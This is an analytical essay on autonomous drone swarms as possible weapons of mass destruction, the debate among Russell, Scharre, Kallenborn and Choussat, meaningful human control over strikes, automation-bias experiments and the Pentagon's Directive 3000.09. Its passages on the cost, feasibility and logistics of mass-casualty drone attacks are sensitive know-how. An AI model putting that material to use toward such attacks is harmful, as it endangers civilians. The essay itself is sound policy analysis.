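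In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell compared massed autonomous drones to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each customer and the company buys more computers when it needs them. He also said autonomy makes little difference in small attacks, because anyone with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots.

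"Just a few people" is too low, because somebody has to transport, charge and launch the drones. If one person could prepare 100 in a day, launching a million in a day would take 10,000 people. That is still a hundredth of the soldiers needed to carry a million rifles. Money is also a serious limit. A million drones would cost $800 million at $800 each, the price used earlier for an FPV drone with a navigation computer. Many states could afford that, but very few armed groups could.

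### *Slaughterbots* and Scharre's objections

Russell felt that officials misunderstood the danger. He told Crowder that a senior US defence official had assured him autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films, but Russell had never worried about that. To show what did worry him, he and the Future of Life Institute released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in 2017. In it, a chief executive demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises faces, and swarms of these drones then kill politicians and activists.

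Zachary Kallenborn, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, cites the fictional company's claim that $25 million of its drones could kill half a city's population. In a city of a million people, that would be $50 per death. By the earlier estimate, drones in Ukraine cost $1,900 to $15,000 per casualty, though their targets were soldiers who expected drone attacks.

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, replied that December in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He called the film "very much science fiction", according to an extract published by his think tank, CNAS (2017). He agreed that the technology existed, but in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) he rejected four assumptions about how governments and terrorists would behave and how well people could defend themselves. Later events support some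 of his objections better than others.

| What the film assumes, according to Scharre | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction | Russia and Ukraine mass-produce attack drones, but larger ones, mainly for use against soldiers and equipment |
| No defence works | Nets, jamming, guns and interceptors stop many drones, but drones still cause most battlefield losses in Ukraine |
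| Governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists | Yemen's Houthi rebels have Shahed-type drones |
| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | Armed groups have launched a dozen or two drones at a time, not thousands |

Scharre wrote that "something as simple as chicken wire" could defeat the film's drones. He later said in Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* that people would invest more in countermeasures as the threat grew. He also thought a ban would not stop terrorists, because the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was already too common.

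Russell and several colleagues answered him point by point. Russell had already argued in his interview with Crowder that a ban could work. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, he said, but a treaty forbids mass-producing them, so nobody does. He thought a drone treaty could likewise keep large quantities off the market, even if it couldn't stop someone from building a few. Russell knew of no effective defence against very large swarms, and said that defenders who relied on their own drones would need them almost everywhere.

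Scharre responded, in an extract from CNAS (2018), that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible and disagreed about how politics and institutions would react. They also had different numbers of drones in mind. Scharre was thinking of terrorists who modify a few hobby drones, which a treaty could hardly prevent. Russell was worried about groups that obtain thousands of finished weapons from a state's factories, and a ban on production could make that much harder.

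### Kallenborn's two premises

Kallenborn's 2020 study for a US Air Force research centre gives the fullest defence of classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. His proposal covers only "armed, fully autonomous drone swarms", whose members move, choose targets and communicate without human control. If people approve the targets, he considered a swarm morally no different from other long-range weapons.

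Kallenborn cites a review that found 20 definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" in use within the US government alone. He therefore asked why people treat these weapons differently. They can kill very large numbers of people, their users cannot reliably spare civilians, and they injure by unusual means such as disease or radiation. Drones with explosives lack the third property, so Kallenborn based his case on the first two. He argued that a swarm can grow large enough to pass any threshold of harm and that its software cannot adequately tell civilians from fighters.

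Kallenborn, in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, suggested 1,000 small armed drones as a rough threshold for counting a swarm as a weapon of mass destruction. He grouped such swarms with chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear ones. He admitted that the number was arbitrary and that a treaty with this limit might lead an enemy to build a swarm of 999.

Kallenborn argues that the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty would apply to swarms labelled weapons of mass destruction, because both treaties restrict where states can place such weapons but do not define the term. The label might also make wars more likely. In a 2012 poll he cites, 17 percent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, but 63 percent said they would if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people. Governments would therefore need good evidence that an attack involved an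 autonomous swarm before treating it as a reason to intervene, and the wreckage of one drone may not provide it.

### Whether the harm has no ceiling

A large enough drone swarm can pass any death toll set as the threshold for mass destruction, but so can enough artillery shells. Kallenborn's first premise therefore separates drones from artillery only when combined with Russell's point about people. An army can launch ten times as many autonomous drones without adding pilots, but it needs many more guns and crews to fire ten times as many shells.

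Even with that addition, the two premises are too broad, because they also describe landmines. An army can lay mines by the million, nobody has to operate them, and they cannot tell a soldier from a child. Governments restrict mines under separate treaties and do not class them as weapons of mass destruction. Unlike mines, drones travel to their victims, so they could do in hours the harm a minefield does over years. A workable definition would have to include how quickly the weapon does its harm. Ten thousand autonomous drones attacking a city in an afternoon might meet that definition, while three million piloted drones spread over a year of fighting would not.

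The harm is proportional to the number of drones only if the hit rate stays the same, which is unlikely in a long attack.

Evidence that thousands of drones can coordinate is weaker than it looks. Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute, pointed out that Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But he says in the notes to his study that the drones in the 2018 Olympics light show followed programmed routes and did not communicate. A US military test announced in 2017 is better evidence because its 103 small drones made decisions together, though they were unarmed.

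Coordination may not matter much in deciding whether massed drones are weapons of mass destruction. Ten thousand drones that chose targets separately could still kill a great many people, and they would be no better at sparing civilians than coordinated drones. Kallenborn's definition excludes them because they do not communicate with each other. If the definition is meant to cover weapons that can kill on this scale without pilots, it should include them.

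### Can a precise weapon be indiscriminate?

One objection to the second premise is that drones are precise. Unlike gas, which drifts with the wind, a drone can hit one person and leave the next unharmed. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, fears drones because of this precision. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* quotes his warning about a weapon that can "selectively kill only a prescribed category of people".

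The objection confuses the ability to hit a target accurately with the ability to choose a lawful one. Humanitarian law requires attackers to aim only at lawful targets. If a drone's software mistakes a farmer's rake for a rifle, the drone may hit the farmer with perfect accuracy. A drone that picks out people by apparent ethnicity, a use Kallenborn warns about, would be selective but would still be attacking civilians. That example doesn't show that the software is unable to tell civilians from soldiers, because the people who set the target profile intended the crime.

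Kallenborn's article for the Modern War Institute calls these swarms "inherently unable to distinguish between military and civilian targets", but in his study he claims this only for the near term. The study cites two roboticists who disagreed about how far robots could improve. Noel Sharkey expected in 2012 that they might gain a limited ability to discriminate, in narrow circumstances, within 50 years. Ronald Arkin argued that they could eventually do better than soldiers, partly because a robot can hold its fire without fearing for its life. Kallenborn thought Arkin had shown that future technology might ease the problem. He also noted that warships on the open sea are easier to distinguish from civilian vessels than soldiers are from civilians on land.

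The second premise is therefore true only in some places and of some software, whereas gas cannot avoid civilians anywhere. The premise holds in cities today because even Ukraine's recognition software cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Better software would change this only if the attacker wanted to use it. Russell replied to Arkin that it is inconsistent to assume both that robots will behave better than well-trained soldiers and that dictators and terrorists will never use them to break the law.

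Targeting errors do more harm when there are more drones. If 10,000 drones each choose one target and 1 percent choose wrongly, they make 100 mistaken attacks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Kallenborn said that one drone could also pass its mistake on to all the others. Viveros Álvarez, in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, gives the example of a drone that mistakes a school bus for a target and leads the rest of the swarm to attack other school buses. She argues that nobody could meaningfully control thousands of drones, and that their software is too unpredictable to pass the legal review required for new weapons.

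Drones that don't communicate don't pass errors to each other, but they may still make the same ones. If they all run the same model and it mistakes a certain kind of bus for an army lorry, they will all tend to make that mistake.

### Choussat's claim that no new technology is needed

Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argued in July 2026 that drones able to kill civilians on a large scale are already possible or very nearly so. Armies still need pilots because software has difficulty coping with camouflage and decoys, avoiding friendly troops and finding the weak points of armoured vehicles. An attacker who doesn't care which civilians die doesn't need most of this, because the software only has to recognise a person. Drones can already find their way through buildings and follow people, and in Choussat's view the remaining work is to combine these abilities in a small,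 cheap drone.

He concedes that energy is the main limit, since an armed FPV drone usually flies for only about 15 minutes. He also accepts that most states have little reason to build such weapons, because armies want drones that can tell targets apart and nuclear powers already have a stronger deterrent. He expects more interest from rogue states that want to threaten a powerful enemy but have no nuclear weapons. Such a state might prefer drones to gas, which is hard to spread over a whole city, or to a disease, which could spread back to its own people.

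Kallenborn, by contrast, found that swarms would be a weak strategic deterrent. A threat deters only if the enemy believes it will work, and Kallenborn listed many reasons to doubt that a swarm would. Researchers at Bard College had counted 537 products for stopping drones, and rain, snow, smoke or strong wind can keep small drones from flying or finding targets. The two conclusions are compatible, because Kallenborn was comparing swarms mainly with nuclear weapons and Choussat with chemical and biological ones. But bad weather could weaken a deterrent based on drones, while it would not weaken one based on nuclear missiles.

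Choussat also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, where readers raised objections. Small drones have a short range, so someone has to bring them close to the target, and a large shipment may not get past border controls or air defences. The attackers would also have to test the system repeatedly without being noticed, and terrorist groups are short of good engineers and often under surveillance. One reader added that terrorists have simpler ways to kill people at random.

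Choussat answered that groups would not need to develop the drones themselves once armies were making them in large numbers. He cited the Shahed, which was expensive to develop but is now cheap enough for the Houthis to use. This is a good reply to the objection about engineering, but it is less convincing on transport and secrecy, because a group that buys finished drones still has to move and store them. Unlike most terrorist groups, the Houthis also control territory and have a state supporting them.

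Choussat is probably close to right about the technology. The parts exist, and the drone that reached Zaporizhzhia combined several of them, though it crashed into a wall and could not search a building. Nobody has shown thousands of such drones working reliably in a city. Turning working parts into a reliable weapon is often the hardest stage of development, so much work may remain even if no new technology is needed.

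### What armed groups have done so far

No attack by massed autonomous drones is known to have killed large numbers of people. The strike in Zaporizhzhia, the best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target, killed three people.

Armed groups have used remotely piloted drones and drones that follow programmed routes. The Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle for Mosul, according to Kallenborn. In January 2018, a Syrian rebel group sent 13 home-made drones against two Russian bases, and Russia said it stopped them all without injuries. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles hit Saudi oil facilities and halved the country's oil output, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. The Houthis claimed responsibility. The drones were probably not fully autonomous, and the damage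 was mainly economic.

In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that attacks by non-state groups would become larger and more autonomous, but probably not large enough to count as mass destruction. No such attack has been that large in the eight years since. A critic discussing *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that three years after *Slaughterbots*, nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, and said this suggested they were neither easy to build nor very useful.

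That argument is weaker now. DSHR's Blog (2024) estimates that the war in Ukraine has made precision strikes 10 to 100 times cheaper. Armed groups and even individuals can now afford them. Software that lets a cheap drone choose its own target has been used in combat for only about two years. The lack of a mass attack so far is good evidence that one was difficult in the past, but weak evidence of how difficult one would be if armies make these drones in large numbers.

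Russell and Kallenborn disagreed about how far the weapons would spread when they spoke to the Future of Life Institute. Kallenborn thought that simple quadcopters would spread easily but that large, sophisticated swarms would be much harder to obtain. He cited Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the Tokyo gas attack, which had money but failed to make a biological weapon. One member fell into a vat of a supposedly deadly toxin and came out unharmed. Russell replied that Aum had to make its own weapons because no company sells biological ones, whereas companies already advertise autonomous drones. He expected small drones to spread like the Kalashnikov, and said 75 million of those rifles were in private hands.

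If Russell is right, the weapons that states make and sell over the next few years matter more than the ones terrorists can build. A 2022 article for the World Economic Forum proposed rules to stop non-state groups from assembling very large numbers of these weapons from civilian products, citing the controls on nuclear material as a precedent. Drone parts are much harder to track than uranium, but an order for 50,000 flight computers is easier to notice than one for five.

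### Why the danger does not depend on superintelligence

The software in these scenarios only has to recognise a person or vehicle in a camera image and steer towards it. It does not need to plan, hold a conversation or understand why it is attacking. Russell told Crowder that such a drone would need to be only 90 percent reliable, or even 50 percent, which makes it easier to build than a self-driving car. An attacker can make up for a high failure rate by buying more drones.

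Massed drones could do great harm while working exactly as their users intended, whereas concern about AI often centres on systems that would outthink people and escape their control. People who expect large-scale harm only after superintelligence arrives may therefore overlook a risk that depends more on factories and export rules. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said in Project Ploughshares' *The military, AI, and why it’s time to worry* that her campaign was worried less about "terminator robots" than about autonomy "beginning to sneak in" to conventional weapons. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that militaries are automating the process of finding and attacking targets one task at a time, so there may be no clear moment when the danger begins.

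More capable AI could coordinate large numbers of drones and change their plan during an attack. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that programs had already beaten professional players at video games where each side commands many units, and he expected developers to combine these abilities with real drones. AI that is better at recognizing civilians could reduce mistakes by armies that want to obey the law, but it could also make those armies more willing to let drones choose targets, and so increase the number of autonomous weapons.

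Help from AI with engineering might be the most important change for armed groups. Choussat expects the United States and China to build fully autonomous drones first, partly because they have advanced AI that can assist with military research. If weaker groups got similar help, a shortage of skilled engineers would protect the public less than it did in Aum's time. The groups would still need money, explosives and somewhere to hide thousands of drones.

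## What human control over a strike has to mean

Many critics of autonomous weapons want every attack to be under "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by the campaign group Article 36. A defence minister had told the British parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The campaigners thought this assurance meant very little, because somebody sets a few parameters before launching even a fully autonomous weapon. They added "meaningful" to raise the question of how much that person must know and do.

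Article 36 set three requirements for human control over a strike. The people who plan an attack must have adequate information about the target area, why each object was proposed as a target, and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The group wanted this control over "individual attacks". One attack could cover several objects, but control would stop being meaningful if the weapon went on to further attacks that each needed a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Many people who took up the phrase dropped "individual attacks". According to UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, their version could therefore mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. An army can control a drone in general, by testing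 it and deciding who may launch it, without anyone knowing whom it will kill in a particular attack. The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is ambiguous in the same way.

### Three accounts of control

Under the strictest account, a person must approve each strike shortly before it happens. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) attributes this demand for a "near-time decision" to Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons. The approval must also involve some thought. Article 36 (2015) says it must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

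On a looser account, people can exercise control before launch by limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Militaries already justify ships' anti-missile guns this way, because the crew knows what sets off the sensor and decides where and when to switch the gun on. Article 36 acknowledged this in 2013 but complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight the limits should be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that NATO's targeting procedures are enough. On this argument, a commander who follows them will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as intended, and one who uses it elsewhere is clearly to blame.

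Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft, give a third account. They start from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. A person acting under the influence of a powerful drug or a severe phobia causes things to happen but can't respond properly to reasons for acting differently. In the same way, they argue, someone can cause a drone strike without the kind of control that makes blame fair. They set two conditions for that control.

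The "tracking" condition requires the whole system, people and machine together, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and change what it did. One example of a failure is software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Software that recognised army lorries by the mud around them could similarly do well at the front but attack a farmer's lorry in mud elsewhere.

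The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system both understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of the strike. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but we trace the blame back to the decision to drink. Nobody meets the condition if the programmers know the weapon's weaknesses but leave its use to commanders who accept responsibility and overestimate the weapon.

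### How the accounts judge the four cases

| Case | Approval of each strike | Limits set beforehand | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance module: a pilot picks the target and software flies the last stretch | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Libya, 2020: a Kargu-2 may have hunted troops without a link | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chasiv Yar, 2024: ten quadcopters reportedly attacked whatever they found in an area | No | Place and probably time, but not target type | Disputable |
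| Zaporizhzhia, 2026: a person chose a petrol station and software probably chose an object there | No | Yes, on paper | Tracking failed |

The guidance module does well on every account of human control as long as it stays locked on the approved target. Its weakness is the delay between approval and impact, which can exceed a minute. If civilians approach the target after jamming has cut the link, the pilot has a strong reason to turn the drone away, but the drone can't respond to that reason. Tracing can also fail, because a recruit who learned the system in a day may not know that the software can lose one truck behind trees and lock onto another.

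We can't tell whether the crews in Libya had control over the Kargu-2's strikes under any account of control, because the UN Panel described what the drone could do and not how the crews used it. If they let it search for targets without a link, nobody approved the strikes. Under accounts that don't require approval, the answer would depend on what limits the crews set and how well they understood the drone. Any rule that requires control will therefore also need to require records of launch settings, so that outsiders can tell whether an army obeyed it.

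The accounts disagree most about Chasiv Yar. Nobody approved the individual strikes. The crew limited where the drones could attack, and the batteries of small quadcopters limit how long they can fly, but the drones were supposed to attack anything they found. Someone who thinks limits are enough would have to say the area was so clearly a battlefield that the target type didn't matter.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account could support either verdict on whether the crew controlled its drones. They argue that a commander who makes an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows can't obey the law has control, because the weapon does what she wants and she is clearly to blame. By that reasoning, a crew that wanted everything in the area dead controlled its drones. But they also write that current robots would be outside meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised in an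 unstructured environment. The answer depends on whose reasons count. The drones may have responded to the crew's reasons, but they could not respond to the reasons for restraint that the law recognises, such as a soldier's surrender. How well the crew understood the weapon is also unclear, since nobody has explained what happened to about seven of the ten drones.

In Zaporizhzhia, the person who chose the petrol station could not see who was there when the drone arrived. One could argue from Article 36's wording that the strike on the station was a single attack on several objects, started by a person's positive action, but the planner would still have lacked the information that Article 36 requires. The limits were tight, with one address and, by the investigators' account, a list of object types, but three people still died because the drone hit a wall on the way. Of these tests, only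 tracking directly identifies the fault, which is that the drone did not respond to a building in its path. As with the driver who decided to drink, responsibility probably traces back to whoever sent an experimental drone over a city.

On all of these accounts, an attack can be under human control and still be unlawful. A pilot who deliberately flies an FPV drone into a civilian has full control of the drone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat control as necessary for acceptable use, but not sufficient.

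### Dignity, responsibility and legal judgement

Some people, including the Holy See, think it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide who dies, however accurate the machine is. Human Rights Watch makes a related legal argument from the Martens Clause, which protects people through the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where treaties have no specific rule. The group says fully autonomous weapons would violate both.

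Artillery is a problem for the dignity argument, because a gunner who shells a trench 20 kilometres away never considers the men in it as individuals. One can answer that the gunner, or an officer, has judged that place and decided to attack it, but then limits set beforehand could also satisfy dignity. The argument requires approval of each strike only if it also condemns a good deal of ordinary warfare, or if being picked out by software is worse than being hit by a shell aimed at no one in particular. Many people feel that it is worse, but it is hard to explain why the victim should feel that way.

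A second concern is the "responsibility gap". Suppose a drone unexpectedly attacks a school bus. The commander did not intend the attack, the programmer did not launch the drone, and punishing the drone would be pointless. Small Wars Journal lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as candidates for blame. Roorda would blame the commander who deployed the drone. But criminal liability usually depends on what the accused knew, intended and was able to do, and naming a commander in a regulation doesn't mean that commander knew what the drone would do.

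Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, listed what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can operate lawfully in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. Armies can narrow the gap in commanders' knowledge by training them and testing the weapons properly. They probably can't close it completely, because even the engineers can't foresee every mistake that a trained recognition model will make. The gap is a reason to use such weapons only where unforeseen mistakes would do little harm, but it doesn't show that a person must approve every strike.

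The most direct argument for human control comes from humanitarian law, which requires weighing civilian harm against military gain but gives no formula for deciding how much harm is too much. British doctrine described this as a problem "difficult for a machine to solve". The group Article 36 objected that no such machine solution exists, because the law requires a person to make a moral judgement and take responsibility for it.

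A commander could make that judgement before launch, as officers do before an artillery barrage. It remains sound only while the facts stay roughly the same, perhaps for hours on the open sea but for less than a minute on a busy street. This argument gives clearer guidance than the other two on how tight the limits should be. In a city, they would have to be so tight that the commander would come close to approving each strike.

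### Arkin, jamming and the shortage of soldiers

Requiring human control could lead to more civilian deaths if the roboticist Ronald Arkin is right that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, motives a robot doesn't have. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke rules programmed into the weapon. If such a machine made fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do, it would be hard to justify human control to the additional victims.

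Critics such as Asaro and Noel Sharkey reply that robots can't make the distinctions the law requires. A robot would have to do more than tell a uniform from ordinary clothes, because civilians sometimes take part in the fighting and soldiers sometimes surrender. Stuart Russell's objection that Arkin's case assumes users who want to obey the law also applies here. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia reported code that listed targets, but nobody has reported any code for when the drone should not attack.

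Drones also weaken Arkin's comparison. The pilot of an FPV drone is usually kilometres from the target and doesn't have to shoot first to survive, so a piloted drone already has the advantage that Arkin wanted from robots. Pilots can still act out of revenge or exhaustion. The best safeguard may be a governor that can veto an attack but can't start one, so that attacks would still need the pilot's approval. Arkin's argument doesn't support using today's machines, though he could still be right about future ones.

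A more practical objection is jamming. A drone that has lost its link can't receive approval, so a strict rule seems to give the enemy an easy defence. This is only partly true, since with the guidance module the pilot approves the strike before the link breaks. A person can also choose a fixed target before launch, as crews do with most Shaheds, or steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable. Under a strict rule, an army would still lose the ability to hunt moving targets beyond the reach of any link. That could be a serious loss, because supply lorries and missile launchers are often such targets.

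Ukraine also has reason to resist strict rules because it has fewer soldiers than Russia and its drone crews are targets. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, says, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." He is probably right about what countries will do, but an existential threat doesn't justify every means. That reasoning would excuse poison gas, and humanitarian law binds the defender as well as the invader. The front also runs through Ukraine, so many of the civilians a Ukrainian drone might mistake for soldiers are Ukrainian. The need to save soldiers is a strong argument for software that makes each pilot more effective, but a weaker one for drones that choose targets near towns.

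### When approval means little

Hoskins also calls keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are constantly pressured to defer to the machine's speed and authority. Correctly agreeing with the software pleases everyone, but an operator who correctly disagrees changes little. Hoskins does not mention that an operator who overrules the software and is wrong may have to explain why.

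The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that produces lists of suspected militants. CIGI's *AI at War* summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that Lavender marked about 37,000 Palestinians early in the Gaza war. Officers reportedly often approved a name in under 20 seconds, despite an error rate of 10 percent, which would mean about 3,700 mistakes. But Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

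If the reviews were that short, a lack of staff does not explain it.

37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours; 37,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 6,200 hours.

An army that gives its reviewers 20 seconds per name has chosen to do so. At ten minutes per name, 26 officers working eight hours a day could have checked the whole list in a month. Ten minutes might still be too little, but it would allow a reviewer to look at the evidence.

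At an hour per target, 125 people working eight-hour days could verify the targets for 1,000 strikes a day, although Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, argues that people can't verify that many. But armies adopt targeting software partly to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the American system Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a side that deliberately shortens the time for checking can't use lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions.

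Massed drones would make the problem worse. If one supervisor had to approve targets for 30 drones and each drone found a possible target within the same ten minutes, the supervisor would have 20 seconds for each decision. Adding supervisors would help, but it would give up much of the saving in pilots that makes autonomy attractive.

Even if a person properly reviews every target, a system that finds targets faster can make the destruction far greater than before. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many of these targets alone because they lacked the time to find them. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives the example of a human team that finds 100 targets a year and a system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

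### What experiments show about deference

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Either mistake can kill people. When the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, and the crew rejected the identification.

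*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone missions, with 135 and 423 participants. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Those disagreements were followed by a fall in accuracy from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment.

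The participants were students and members of the public, and they could not look at the evidence again. People who are barely sure of an answer may reasonably defer to a partner. Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human partner, so part of the effect may be a tendency to defer to anyone who disagrees.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023). The cadets had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. In the easier trials where the algorithm was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time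 and the public 18.2 percent. Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a person or a machine.

The study's finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than deference, is probably misleading. The cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, and an algorithm advised them in about 44 percent of trials, which gives roughly 519, close to the published total of 516. That total therefore seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to change the answer. The study's headline rates for following wrong advice, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9 percent for the public, use the same totals, so they understate how often people gave way when the advice was wrong.

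*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, has the largest military sample. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system rather than from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but stresses that this is a single study.

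The result is hard to reconcile with 20-second approvals in Gaza. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract, and one of its readers wondered whether the participants were more careful because researchers were watching. The experiment also measured willingness to approve, and soldiers who distrust a machine in general can still miss its mistakes. Another reader, who had gone through the paper's tables, noted that vengeful feelings towards the enemy were associated with more approvals, which gives some support to Arkin's worry about human emotion.

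The study closest to a drone pilot's task was *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues. In 2024 they showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of a person approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of recognition software, either right or wrong, but the labels made no significant difference. In one set of clips the trainees did worse when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not measurably help. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and with 81 people a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

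These results are more consistent than they seem, because people deferred to the software most often when they could not check for themselves and ignored it when they had a clear view. The software's past performance also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI system. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 percent. Recognition software that is nearly always right may therefore get the least scrutiny when it makes a mistake. None of the experiments tested exhausted crews who had worked with the same software for months.

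A Ukrainian pilot who finds a truck and then locks on has judged the target independently. If the software highlights the truck first, as the Bumblebee's does, the pilot starts from the software's label, often with a picture degraded by jamming. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best remedies for this make people check the machine's output for themselves. Drone software could hide its label until the pilot has identified the target, but that would take a few seconds, which the pilot may not always have.

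## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, and what Britain and Ukraine allow

American policy does not require a person to approve each strike, although officials often say it does. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, contains no such requirement. Yet a Defense Department official said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz (2025), who helped update the directive as a Pentagon official, lists the requirement among the myths about it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

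The Pentagon issued its rule on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The revision lengthened the rule from 15 pages to 24, mostly by adding ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews. Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's current rule, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it before fielding, even if a supervisor can override the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

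Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, whose operator selects the target
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects

The second and third exemptions also cover only weapons that attack objects. A weapon that selects people as targets therefore needs the senior review unless it is a mine, which the directive does not cover. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review.

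The rule would apply to the weapons discussed so far roughly as follows.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a guidance module | No | The pilot selects the target |
| Phalanx firing at missiles | No | It is supervised and defends a crewed ship |
| Interceptor that picks out Shaheds near a base, with a supervisor | Probably not | It defends a base against objects |
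| Harpy | Yes | It searches for radars with nobody supervising |
| Quadcopters that attack whatever they find in an area | Yes | They select people and vehicles |
| Landmine | No | The directive excludes mines |

Engineers can do a lot of work before the first senior review, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review. The directive's definition of "fielding" also excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no expiry date for a waiver.

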